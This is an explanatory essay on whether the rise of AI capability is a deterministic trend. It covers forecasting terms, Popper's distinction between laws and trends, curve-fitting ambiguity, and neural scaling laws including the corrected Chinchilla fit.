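# Is "AI will surpass humans" a deterministic trend? Extrapolating AI progress and forecasting it

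## What the claim says and the terms needed to test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build computer systems that do tasks for which people need intelligence, such as translating, writing software or proving theorems. Researchers measure how well these systems perform, and several of those measures have risen at a fairly steady rate for years. People often conclude from these trends that AI will surpass humans. Some treat this as a guess about the future, while others treat it as something close to a law of nature, with only the date uncertain.

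In January 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave one of the more careful versions of the claim. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that if "the exponential" continues, AI will become "better than humans at essentially everything" within a few years at most. He called the continuation "not certain" but said a decade of evidence supports it. His later essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* bases the claim on scaling laws, which are fitted curves that link a neural network's prediction error to its size, data or computing power. He says these laws predict an exponential rise in general cognitive ability, and that another year or two of this trend would probably bring "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Elon Musk's version, reported in Ingham's (2026) *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*, adds little to the prediction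 in that headline.

### Five things the claim leaves open

To test the claim that "AI will surpass humans", we must first specify at which tasks, by what measure, compared with which humans, by when, and under what conditions.

The choice of tasks alone can change the forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires companies to deploy the machines. AI has advanced a long way in the three years since the survey, so the 69-year gap matters more here than the dates themselves. Even when the definition stays the same, framing the question differently can shift the estimates by ten to fifteen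 years.

Whether AI surpasses humans at every task depends on the tasks it does worst, and it surpassed them at some tasks long ago. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human, but it could operate only in the universe of a Go board, as Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan (2025) said in his talk *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*. Language models are far broader, but their abilities are still uneven. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) cites a framework that grades AI across ten cognitive domains, on which GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% overall and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Because the overall score is an average, it can rise a lot with little improvement in the weakest domain. Current models did very well at reading, writing and mathematics but badly at long-term memory storage.

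Testing the claim also requires specifying how performance is measured. ARC-AGI-3 is a test that puts an AI system into interactive environments without stating any rules or goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test and lets it carry notes forward. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness. Any claim about whether GPT-6 Astra has mastered this test therefore depends on the choice of harness.

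Some measures have no human level marked on them. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Perplexity has real advantages for tracking progress, but Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it covers only the first stage of training. It leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a web page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raises a more basic problem. It accepts that a trend line that has been straight for many years often stays straight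 for another year or two, but argues that nobody knows in advance which perplexity corresponds to which level of skill at chess, let alone at larger tasks. Someone could therefore predict a model's perplexity correctly without predicting what the model can do.

Sources compare AI with very different humans or groups of humans. O'Neill and colleagues use "the average human being" when they list tasks on which AI has caught up. Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, uses "top humans", according to The Express Tribune's *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026). Kaplan's talk extends the comparison to whole organisations and the entire scientific community. The choice matters because a system could be better at chemistry than nearly everyone and still be of no use to the few people whose work advances the field.

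Musk gives a date, within five years of July 2026, but Ingham's headline has "will" where the summary beneath it has "may". No outcome in 2031 could disprove the statement that AI may surpass human intelligence by then, so it would need a probability. "A few years" has a similar defect, since the speaker can always extend the deadline.

Most careful speakers express their doubts in the conditions they attach. Amodei's condition is that the exponential continues. If "the exponential" means the growth of general ability, the condition nearly contains the conclusion, since AI will pass humans if it keeps improving until it has passed them. If it means a measured series, such as prediction error, the condition doesn't assume the conclusion, but the argument then needs another step linking some value of that series to "better than humans at essentially everything". Yudkowsky and Soares write on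 their page that nobody can supply that step. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, attaches a different sort of condition. He writes that AIs capable of all remote work might arrive within a year "if trends continue and we don't slow down", and adds that they also might not. The condition about slowing down makes the date depend partly on what people choose.

A version with all five gaps filled might read: "By the end of 2028, an AI agent working without human help will complete at least 90% of a fixed sample of freelance projects at least as well as a median professional in that trade, as rated by blind judges, provided that no law or agreement caps the computing power used in training." Every choice in that sentence is debatable, but the judges could determine in January 2029 whether it came true.

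### What was already true in late 2026

Some versions of the claim are already true if they name specific tasks. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day. Mathematicians had never proved the conjecture without AI, but a person and a model found this proof together, so it doesn't show what the model could have done alone. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra surpassed human performance on 96% of the levels, according to an ARC Prize announcement quoted in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal,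 2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with a special test setup. But on the Remote Labor Index, which tests open-ended paid work using real freelance projects, Claude Fable 5.2 still fell short of human professionals on more than half the projects in Anthropic's results of November 2026. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, had expected this kind of gap, writing in September that GPT-6 Astra would probably do best where answers can be verified and run into plenty of problems on open-ended tasks. Even Wang, who wrote in November that "superintelligence is arriving", named know-how in particular domains, "plumbing" and experimentation as the remaining obstacles, in the post covered by *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

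### Exponential growth and doubling time

"The exponential" in Amodei's sentence is a mathematical term. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The time it takes to double is its doubling time, and if that is $T$, a quantity that starts at $x_0$ has reached

$$x(t) = x_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}$$

after a time $t$. Take a doubling time of 7 months. A year then contains 12/7, or about 1.7, doublings, and $2^{12/7}$ is about 3.3, so the quantity grows 3.3-fold a year.

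The figure of 7 months comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take humans. Kaplan told his audience in June 2025 that METR had found this length was doubling roughly every 7 months. At that rate, if models can complete one-hour tasks now, they will complete tasks of about 3.3 hours after one year, 11 hours after two years and 35 hours after three.

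On an ordinary plot, data like these lie almost flat along the bottom and then shoot up at the right-hand edge. It is tempting to look for the moment when things took off, but there isn't one. The apparent bend sits wherever the scale of the vertical axis happens to put it, and it moves when somebody adds another year of data. For this reason people usually draw such series on a logarithmic plot, where each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by the same amount, say from 1 to 10 and from 10 to 100. Taking logarithms of the formula gives

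$$\log x(t) = \log x_0 + \frac{\log 2}{T}\,t,$$

which is a straight line. The steeper the line, the shorter the doubling time, and a change in the growth rate appears as a kink. These are the straight lines that people have in mind when they say that AI progress is steady. A steady line on this kind of plot means ever larger absolute gains.

### Extrapolation and forecast

Extrapolation extends a curve fitted to past data beyond the last data point. It gives a value for any future date, assuming that later data will follow the same curve.

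A forecast assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a checkable question and states the conditions under which those probabilities apply. Once the answer is known, anyone can score the forecast.

O'Neill and colleagues fit an exponential to data from 2019 to 2025, get a doubling time of about 7 months, and conclude that AI systems are becoming "over three times more capable each year". Extrapolated to 2030, the curve makes AI roughly 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 and 200 times as capable as GPT-5. The arithmetic holds up because 5,000-fold growth takes a little over twelve doublings, or about seven years, which is the time from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the spring of 2030. But the data track the difficulty of the tasks that models completed with an 80% chance of success, measured by how long the tasks take people. Even if an AI could do tasks 5,000 times as long, it's unclear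 what it would mean to call it 5,000 times as capable, and the figure doesn't show whether it would reach human level. O'Neill and colleagues write that it "remains to be seen" whether the trend applies to real-world tasks.

To turn this into a forecast, we would need a question about a particular task, probabilities for different dates, and a statement of what has to stay the same. Mowshowitz's sentence about remote work has tasks, a date and conditions, and lacks only a number for "might". Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to also ask how the expected dates would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios, because an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can infer very little about whether a given policy would change that chance.

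### Three meanings of "deterministic"

People who call the rise of AI deterministic may mean that a law governs it, that it follows a fixed line in the statistical sense, or that it will happen regardless of what anyone decides. Evidence for one meaning is not evidence for the other two, so the following sections test each separately.

Kaplan's 2025 talk comes closest to claiming that AI progress follows a law. Kaplan, a former theoretical physicist, described the trends he and his colleagues had found in training neural networks as "as precise as anything that you see in physics or astronomy". He then inferred, as most arguments of this type do, that we should expect a relationship that has held over many orders of magnitude to keep holding for a long time. But a law has to hold whenever its stated conditions are met, even when other things change. A precise fit is a reason to suspect a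 law, but it doesn't show which changes the regularity would survive.

Statisticians use "deterministic" more narrowly. A series has a deterministic trend if it returns to a fixed line after each shock, and a stochastic trend if the effect of every shock is permanent. Suppose a chip shortage sets the industry back six months. If the trend is deterministic, progress then runs faster than usual until the series is back on its old line, and a date predicted from that line years earlier still holds. If the trend is stochastic, every later date slips by six months, later shocks accumulate on top of that, and uncertainty grows the further ahead one looks. Over a few years, both kinds of series can look equally straight on a plot.

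The remaining meaning is inevitability. The general doctrine is usually called technological determinism, which O'Neill and colleagues define as the idea that technological change "is inevitable and bound to increase indefinitely". In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, the essayist James O'Sullivan (2025) criticizes the AI version as a story that serves the technology leaders who tell it, because they present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only ones who can make it safe. His suspicion about their motives may be fair, but their prediction could still be correct.

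Wang's position is more awkward for believers in inevitability, because he expects superintelligence and runs a laboratory that is trying to build it. In the same series of posts, he announced that superintelligence was arriving, called the view that it is inevitable "lazy thinking", and pointed to Meta's decision to hold back its Muse model for months. He can hold both views without contradiction, because a scaling law relates a network's error to the resources used to train it, and companies decide how much to put in. Kaplan said as much in 2025, when he explained progress by a simple method for making AI better and added that "we're turning that crank".

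A defender of inevitability can argue that no single company's decision matters, because a rival will go ahead instead. Pachocki's proposal is meant to solve this problem. Companies would adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and each would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan, who had compared the trends to physics in 2025, responded in December 2026 by publishing Anthropic's curve and offering to work on shared measures for setting the pace.

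## Laws, trends and what each lets one predict

Kaplan compared the trends in AI to physics because the measurements lie so close to the fitted curve. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against Marxism and other doctrines of historical destiny, the philosopher Karl Popper instead distinguished laws from trends by the kind of statement each one is. A law is universal and conditional, meaning that a certain result follows wherever and whenever certain conditions hold. A trend is a statement about one series over one period. Even if it fits that series to three decimal places, it may be only a record of something that happened once.

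Farnam Street's blog post *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reprints a passage in which Popper uses a thread to illustrate a law. Suppose the law is that every thread of a certain structure breaks under any weight above one pound. The initial conditions are that a particular thread has that structure and that somebody hangs two pounds on it. The law and the initial conditions together imply that the thread will break, but neither implies it alone. The same deduction is an explanation if we make it after the thread has snapped and a prediction if we make it before.

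Most predictions in science have the form "if X happens, Y will happen". Some sound unconditional, such as the date of the next eclipse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives his explanation that astronomers make these predictions by combining their laws with the information that the required conditions hold. Over long periods, this works only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent". Immense stretches of empty space isolate the solar system, but an economy has no comparable isolation.

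### What a trend depends on

A trend also depends on conditions, but a plot of the trend doesn't show them. Popper's example was a trend Marx had described towards the accumulation of means of production, such as factories and machines. Popper wrote that we should hardly expect it to persist in a rapidly shrinking population, and that the population might shrink for non-economic reasons, perhaps through some biochemical effect of an industrial environment. If the population had grown throughout the period on record, nobody could tell from the figures on machinery that the trend depended on population.

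A population, for example, grows exponentially if births exceed deaths by a constant fraction of the population each year. At 2% a year, it doubles about every 35 years. That holds for people, rabbits or bacteria as long as the fraction stays constant, but for people it hasn't. According to Discover's *Ten Myths of Population*, the world's population took about 1,650 years to double from 250 million to 500 million, under 200 years to reach one billion, another 100 to reach two billion and 45 more to reach four. The growth rate peaked at around 2% in 1965. Someone who treated that year's doubling time as a law would have expected more than three times as many people by 2026 as in 1965, but there are about two and a half times as many. Before 1965, the same assumption would have predicted too few people, because the doubling time kept shrinking.

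Popper used the word "historicism" for the view that history follows discoverable laws, patterns or trends from which we can predict its course. He thought its "central mistake" was to believe in absolute trends, which depend on no initial conditions and so continue whatever happens. He named technical progress among the trends that had inspired historicism. He recommended repeatedly trying to imagine circumstances in which a trend would disappear, to find out what it depends on. Historicists can't do this, he argued, because they can't imagine a world without their favourite trend.

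A condition in Popper's sense is something the trend depends on, such as companies continuing to increase the computing power they use for training. Amodei's proviso that the exponential continues is not such a condition.

Trends can still support predictions. Popper allowed for "explained trends", which persist as long as certain specific conditions do, and anyone who knows those conditions can make a good conditional prediction. So the view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to him, that no prediction, conditional or unconditional, can rest on a trend, seems too strong. The usual problem is that people don't know the conditions a trend depends on. *Philosophy and Ideology* (Jordan, 1963) gives the example of a demographer who assumes that the causes of births and deaths will stay the same. The estimate may be accurate for the near future, but over a longer period the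 causes that the demographer left out have a noticeable effect.

Jordan also warns that a successful extrapolation shows only that the trend has persisted, whereas a successful prediction deduced from a theory supports the theory. This is slightly too strict, since a trend that has persisted through a recession evidently doesn't depend on a booming economy. But we learn this only because conditions changed, and another year of the same conditions would have added very little.

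Popper's distinction also leaves open whether society has laws of its own. Hudelson, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia, argued in 1980 that Popper never showed that laws of social development can't exist, or that we couldn't know them if they did. So one has to judge a claimed law of AI progress by the evidence for it, and can't dismiss it just because it concerns something people do.

Masrani argues in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* that climate scientists can look far ahead because they use physical laws, such as the relation between temperature and water vapour, whereas people who predict superintelligence have only trends, and trends stop. He was answering Max Daniel of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, who held that the two problems differ in degree and not in kind. Daniel seems to have the better case. How warm the planet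 will be in 2100 depends on emissions, which depend on policies and on technologies not yet invented, so a climate projection combines physical laws with assumptions about society. Those laws are well tested, though, and it is fair to ask whether predictions about AI contain anything comparable.

Masrani then lists "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" among "completely nonsensical predictions". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI as capable as people in all areas.) The distinction between laws and trends doesn't support this. Once someone defines AGI, the prediction could turn out false by its deadline, which is what Popper demanded of a scientific statement. The possibility that a trend will stop is a reason to give the prediction a lower probability. Masrani also mocked the idea that the language model GPT-3 was a step closer to superintelligence than GPT-2, but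 after AI's work in mathematics in 2026, that idea seems more reasonable than dismissing it.

### Can anyone predict the growth of knowledge?

Masrani relies even more on another of Popper's arguments, which he regards as a proof that predicting the future of humanity is impossible. Popper put it in the preface to the 1957 book, in five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
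2. We can't predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So we can't predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history, that is, no science of historical development that supports predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. So historicism, which has such predictions as its aim, collapses.

If the argument is sound, it applies directly to AI, where progress consists largely of discoveries. The argument depends mostly on step 2, which Popper defended briefly by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could write down tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it.

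Popper didn't count this as a proof. Naimisha Forest's blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* recounts that the full version of the argument appeared only in 1982, in *The Open Universe*. There he set out to show that no scientific predictor, whether a human scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. He concluded that a society can't scientifically predict its own future knowledge either. He credited the technique to a personal communication from Alan Turing around 1950.

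Popper wrote that his argument still allows predictions that certain developments will take place under certain conditions, and that it rules out historical predictions only to the extent that new knowledge affects the outcome. Some of his admirers drop this restriction. In *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, Masrani disagrees with one of them, the podcaster Brett Hall, who had written that all predictions involving people are prophecies. Masrani replies that if every such prediction were bound to be wrong, one could reverse it and be right. His example of a legitimate prediction comes from the economist Javier Milei, later president of Argentina, who wrote that if the country lifted its currency controls without a strong rise in confidence, inflation would climb to 150%, or in the bad case to around 450%. Milei also expects technology to bring about an economic "singularity" that ends scarcity,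 but he doesn't say when. Masrani thinks Popper's argument does apply to that prediction.

Other critics attack step 2 itself. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* argues that it is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know and we don't, then we don't know any of it now. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. That is correct, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The article accepts that unforeseen discoveries will shape history, but this is an expectation based on experience, and Popper had promised a refutation on strictly logical grounds. The article also mentions a looser reply, that people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing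 how to build a set.

For AI, the most important reply is that one can predict how fast an index will rise without predicting any of the inventions behind it. An insurer can estimate how many of its customers will die next year without knowing which ones. Similarly, someone who extended METR's 7-month doubling time from June 2025 did not need to know what the next training method would be. If hundreds of small discoveries each add a little to an index, their sum can be much steadier than any of them. *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism* (1995) cites a related defence of social prediction, published by Margaret Gilbert and Fred Berger in 1975, that emphasises the type of future knowledge involved.

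The reply works because step 2 is ambiguous. "The growth of knowledge" can mean what people will discover or how quickly they will discover it. Popper's argument covers only the first, so it doesn't rule out predicting the speed alone.

But a rate of progress is itself a trend, so anyone who gives this reply must still meet Popper's earlier demand to say what the rate depends on. The sum is also steady only while no single discovery dominates it. An invention that made training a hundred times cheaper would bend the curve upwards, and the curve would flatten if researchers exhausted one method without finding a successor. Popper was right that nobody can date such an invention by working out in advance what it is. McDonough similarly concludes that the argument refutes only the forms of historicism that claim to be scientific. The argument counts against a supposed law of history that ends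 in superintelligence, but not against a forecast of a 30% chance of a certain score by a certain date.

### Many curves through the same points

Even if the conditions hold and no discovery upsets the trend, a forecaster still has to choose which curve to extend. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that observations alone can't settle that choice. He invented a colour word, "grue", for anything that is either examined before a certain date and green, or not examined before then and blue. If that date is still in the future, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two statements imply different colours for the first emerald dug up after the date.

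The same thing happens with curves. Take an index that stands at 1, 2 and 4 in years 0, 1 and 2. The doubling curve $2^t$ passes through all three points and gives 8 for year 3. But so does every curve of the form

$$x(t) = 2^t + c\,t(t-1)(t-2)$$

pass through the three points, whatever the value of $c$, because the added term is zero in years 0, 1 and 2. In year 3 the term equals $6c$, so the curve with $c = 1$ gives 14 and the curve with $c = -1$ gives 2. By year 10 they stand at 1,744 and 304, with the doubling curve between them at 1,024. A measurement in year 3 would leave only one value of $c$, but one could then multiply the added term by $(t-3)$ and start again. New data eliminate particular rivals and always leave infinitely many others.

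Simplicity alone can't determine which curve to extrapolate, because which curve looks simplest depends on the axes. An exponential is straight on a logarithmic plot but bent on an ordinary one, and stretching the vertical axis suitably can make any steadily rising curve straight. Goodman made the same point about words, since someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need to mention a date to define "green". His solution was to prefer the terms people have long used in successful predictions. This favors "green" over "grue" for describing emeralds, but AI benchmarks have no comparable history.

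For AI, the competing curves are more plausible than the one with the cubic term above. A curve that flattens when the money runs out can fit the early points about as well as one that never flattens, especially if the measurements are noisy. Choosing between them requires knowing something about what produces the points.

### How far a regularity holds

Popper's division into laws and trends is too coarse. Even the law about the thread fails if somebody holds a flame to the thread, and most regularities outside fundamental physics hold only "other things being equal". *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism* calls such a clause a "normalcy condition" and borrows an example from the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen: if a meteor destroyed human society, this wouldn't refute the theory that societies normally tend to develop their productive forces. That is reasonable, but the clause is easy to abuse,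 because people who can call any setback abnormal after it happens can never be proved wrong. They should therefore say beforehand what would count as interference.

James Woodward, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), turned the question into one of degree. He called a relation between X and Y invariant if it keeps holding when somebody intervenes on X, which means changing X in a way that can affect Y only through X. For example, a spring stretches in proportion to the weight hung on it, whatever weight an experimenter chooses, up to the point where the spring deforms permanently. Engineers who know that range can rely on the relation without deciding whether it is a law. The relation between a barometer and the weather is not invariant in this sense, because the needle falls before a storm but pushing it down doesn't cause one.

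The barometer is still useful for predicting storms as long as nobody tampers with it, and a trend can likewise be useful while conditions stay roughly the same. But the claim that AI will surpass humans whatever anyone does is about what happens when conditions change, and a trend's good record while conditions were stable isn't enough to support it.

Plots of AI capability against the calendar are also limited because nobody can intervene on the date. Models improve because of the work people do and the resources they use, not because time passes. To test such a curve for invariance, one has to replace the date with quantities that people can change, such as spending, chips or data. Neural scaling laws already have this form, because engineers choose how much computing power to use. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, has only a date on its horizontal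 axis. A trend may also depend partly on people's belief in it, if they invest because they expect it to continue.

We can therefore test any regularity in AI by asking which changes it holds under and whether those changes have happened, in an experiment or in history. World population kept growing through two world wars, so its growth didn't depend on peace, but the growth rate fell once families had fewer children. A change that hasn't happened is not evidence for or against a regularity. If spending on AI rose in every year of a series, the series can't show what would happen in a year when spending fell, however closely the points follow the trend line.

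## Scaling laws of neural networks

Neural scaling laws are the closest thing in AI to laws in Woodward's sense. They predict a network's loss (its prediction error on text) from its size, the amount of text it learns from, and the computing power (compute) used to train it.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how a model's loss is calculated. After reading "I really like", the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 1% gives 4.6. The loss on a test text is the average over all its tokens. Log-perplexity, which Pachocki proposed to track, is another name for this average.

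### How the formula came about

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and eight colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes and plotted their losses. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fell close to straight lines, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. A straight line on such a plot is a power law. If $C$ is compute and $L$ is loss, it reads

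$$L \propto C^{-\kappa},$$

and Kaplan's group measured an exponent $\kappa$ of about 0.05.

With an exponent of 0.05, loss falls slowly as compute grows. Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05} \approx 0.89$, an 11% reduction. Halving the loss requires $2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20}$, or about a million, times as much compute.

Kaplan's group also calculated how to divide additional compute between a larger network and more training text. For ten times the compute, they recommended a network about 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text.

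Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised that advice in 2022. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that a network twice as large should be trained on twice as much text. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter. It outperformed DeepMind's Gopher, a network four times as large trained with about the same compute.

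The two groups disagreed mostly because of details in how they trained their models and counted parameters and computation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) cites two proposed explanations. Pearce and Song attributed much of the discrepancy to Kaplan's group not counting the parameters that turn tokens into numbers the network can process. Porian and colleagues attributed it to the computation in the last layer, the length of the warm-up phase in training, and settings that should have varied with model size.

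Hoffmann's group also fitted a formula that treats size and text separately:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large network trained on infinite text, because nobody can predict every next word. The second and third terms are the loss added by having a finite network and finite text. $A$ and $B$ set how large these terms are, while the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. All five constants come from fitting the formula to training runs.

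This fit turned out to be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the runs from a scatter plot in the original paper, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. Their fit to these runs gave clearly different constants.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
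| Floor $E$ | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| $A$ | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| Exponent for size, $\alpha$ | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| $B$ | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| Exponent for text, $\beta$ | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

A lead researcher on the original paper confirmed the cause. The group had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, so the software searching for the best constants stopped too early. They had also rounded $\beta$ to 0.28 in print, which alone inflated the text penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset.

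The same bug made the result look far too precise. Hoffmann's group reported that the best network size grows as compute raised to a power between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, while the group had probably done fewer than 500. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the analysis and found an interval more than forty times as wide. The practical advice still holds, because the best ratio under the corrected formula is 20 tokens per parameter, the same as Chinchilla's.

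We can put Chinchilla into the corrected formula. With $N$ at 70 billion and $D$ at 1.4 trillion, the loss is

$$1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 \approx 1.97.$$

So the formula puts Chinchilla only 0.16 above the floor, and the correction had moved the floor by 0.12. Kaplan's comparison with physics holds for how smoothly the measurements follow a curve, but this fit left a lot of doubt about how much room for improvement remained.

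The floor also changes the meaning of the million-fold figure. The 2020 power law has no floor, so the loss can halve again and again. If the floor is at 1.82, a loss of 1.97 can never halve, and only the distance above the floor can. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, shows how this distance depends on compute. Training takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, and if one divides them between size and text in the best way, the formula becomes

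$$L(C) \approx E + K\,C^{-\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta},$$

where $K$ is another constant. With the corrected exponents, $\kappa$ is about 0.18, and halving the distance takes about 49 times the compute. The exponent of 0.05 describes the whole loss and the exponent of 0.18 only the part above the floor, so one can't put one in place of the other.

### Why the loss might fall so regularly

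Several laboratory leaders, including Amodei and Kaplan, treat the regularity as fundamental. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes modern AI methods as mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from "training a compressor" on a very large body of data. Prediction and compression are equivalent, because a good predictor of a text can be used to give its likely tokens short codes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the post "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile" (quoted in Mowshowitz). But neither Pachocki nor Altman explains why the loss should follow a power law rather than some other falling curve.

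One explanation, which Eric Michaud and colleagues developed, starts from how often different pieces of knowledge are useful. Suppose a network learns the most useful pieces first, and the $k$-th most useful piece comes up with a frequency proportional to $1/k^{1+\alpha}$. Words in ordinary text have roughly this kind of distribution, with a few very common ones and a long tail of rare ones. A network with room for $n$ pieces still makes errors on all the others, and these add up to

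$$\sum_{k>n} \frac{1}{k^{1+\alpha}} \approx \frac{1}{\alpha\, n^{\alpha}}.$$

If $n$ grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the loss above the floor falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, which is the second term of the formula. In 2021, Marcus Hutter derived a similar curve for the amount of data.

Kaplan and the physicist Utkarsh Sharma proposed a geometric explanation. They treated the data as points in a $d$-dimensional space. The network divides this space into cells and treats all points within a cell in much the same way. More parameters allow more and smaller cells. Halving the width of the cells takes twice as many cells in one dimension, but $2^{20}$ times as many, about a million, in 20 dimensions. Since the error depends on the width, the exponent gets smaller as $d$ grows.

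In both explanations, the exponent depends mainly on the data. A better network design can reduce the penalties by a constant factor, but it doesn't change how common rare facts are or how many dimensions the data have. Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu reported in 2017 that improved models shifted the error curve down without noticeably changing its exponent.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) provides related evidence, though about efficiency rather than the exponent. Patel and Han combined each year's published training recipe with each year's public text collections, from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. Better data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better models by 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent. Patel and Han think the comparison undervalues work on models, because that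 work mainly helped by making very large training runs possible. They also suspect that clean data matters less for large networks, which have capacity to spare.

If the data explanation is right, the law depends on the statistics of the text that networks train on. Companies can change those statistics by training on different text, including text generated by other models.

### Which changes the law survives

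Engineers have deliberately changed every variable in the formula. Chinchilla was a real test of it because the model had more than four times as many parameters as the largest models in the main experiment and was trained on nearly three times as much text. Lu adds that the relation between compute and loss has held across changes in architecture, lower numerical precision, and sparse networks, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

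The formula doesn't fit every model. Five of the runs that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and the formula fits them badly. Some of these had losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar compute. The constants are also less general than the shape of the curve, much as springs all stretch in proportion to the load but differ in stiffness. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by Bi and others in which the best number of tokens per parameter was lower for higher-quality text. So a company that changes its data has to measure the constants again.

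The formula contains no date, so forecasting one requires a separate assumption about how fast compute grows. Lu assumes that a developer uses the same physical resources every year while its chips and software become more efficient. Suppose the developer starts with one year's worth of compute and needs the 49-fold increase that halves the distance to the floor. Under the same scaling law, this takes 48 years if efficiency doesn't improve, about eight if it doubles every two years, and about six if it doubles every 16 months.

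OpenAI's losses have fallen much less steadily over calendar time than the word "law" suggests. In November 2026, the company published the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to these losses, which fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Anyone who had extended the first line in January 2026 would have expected the next year's improvement to take seven years. The factor of seven is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

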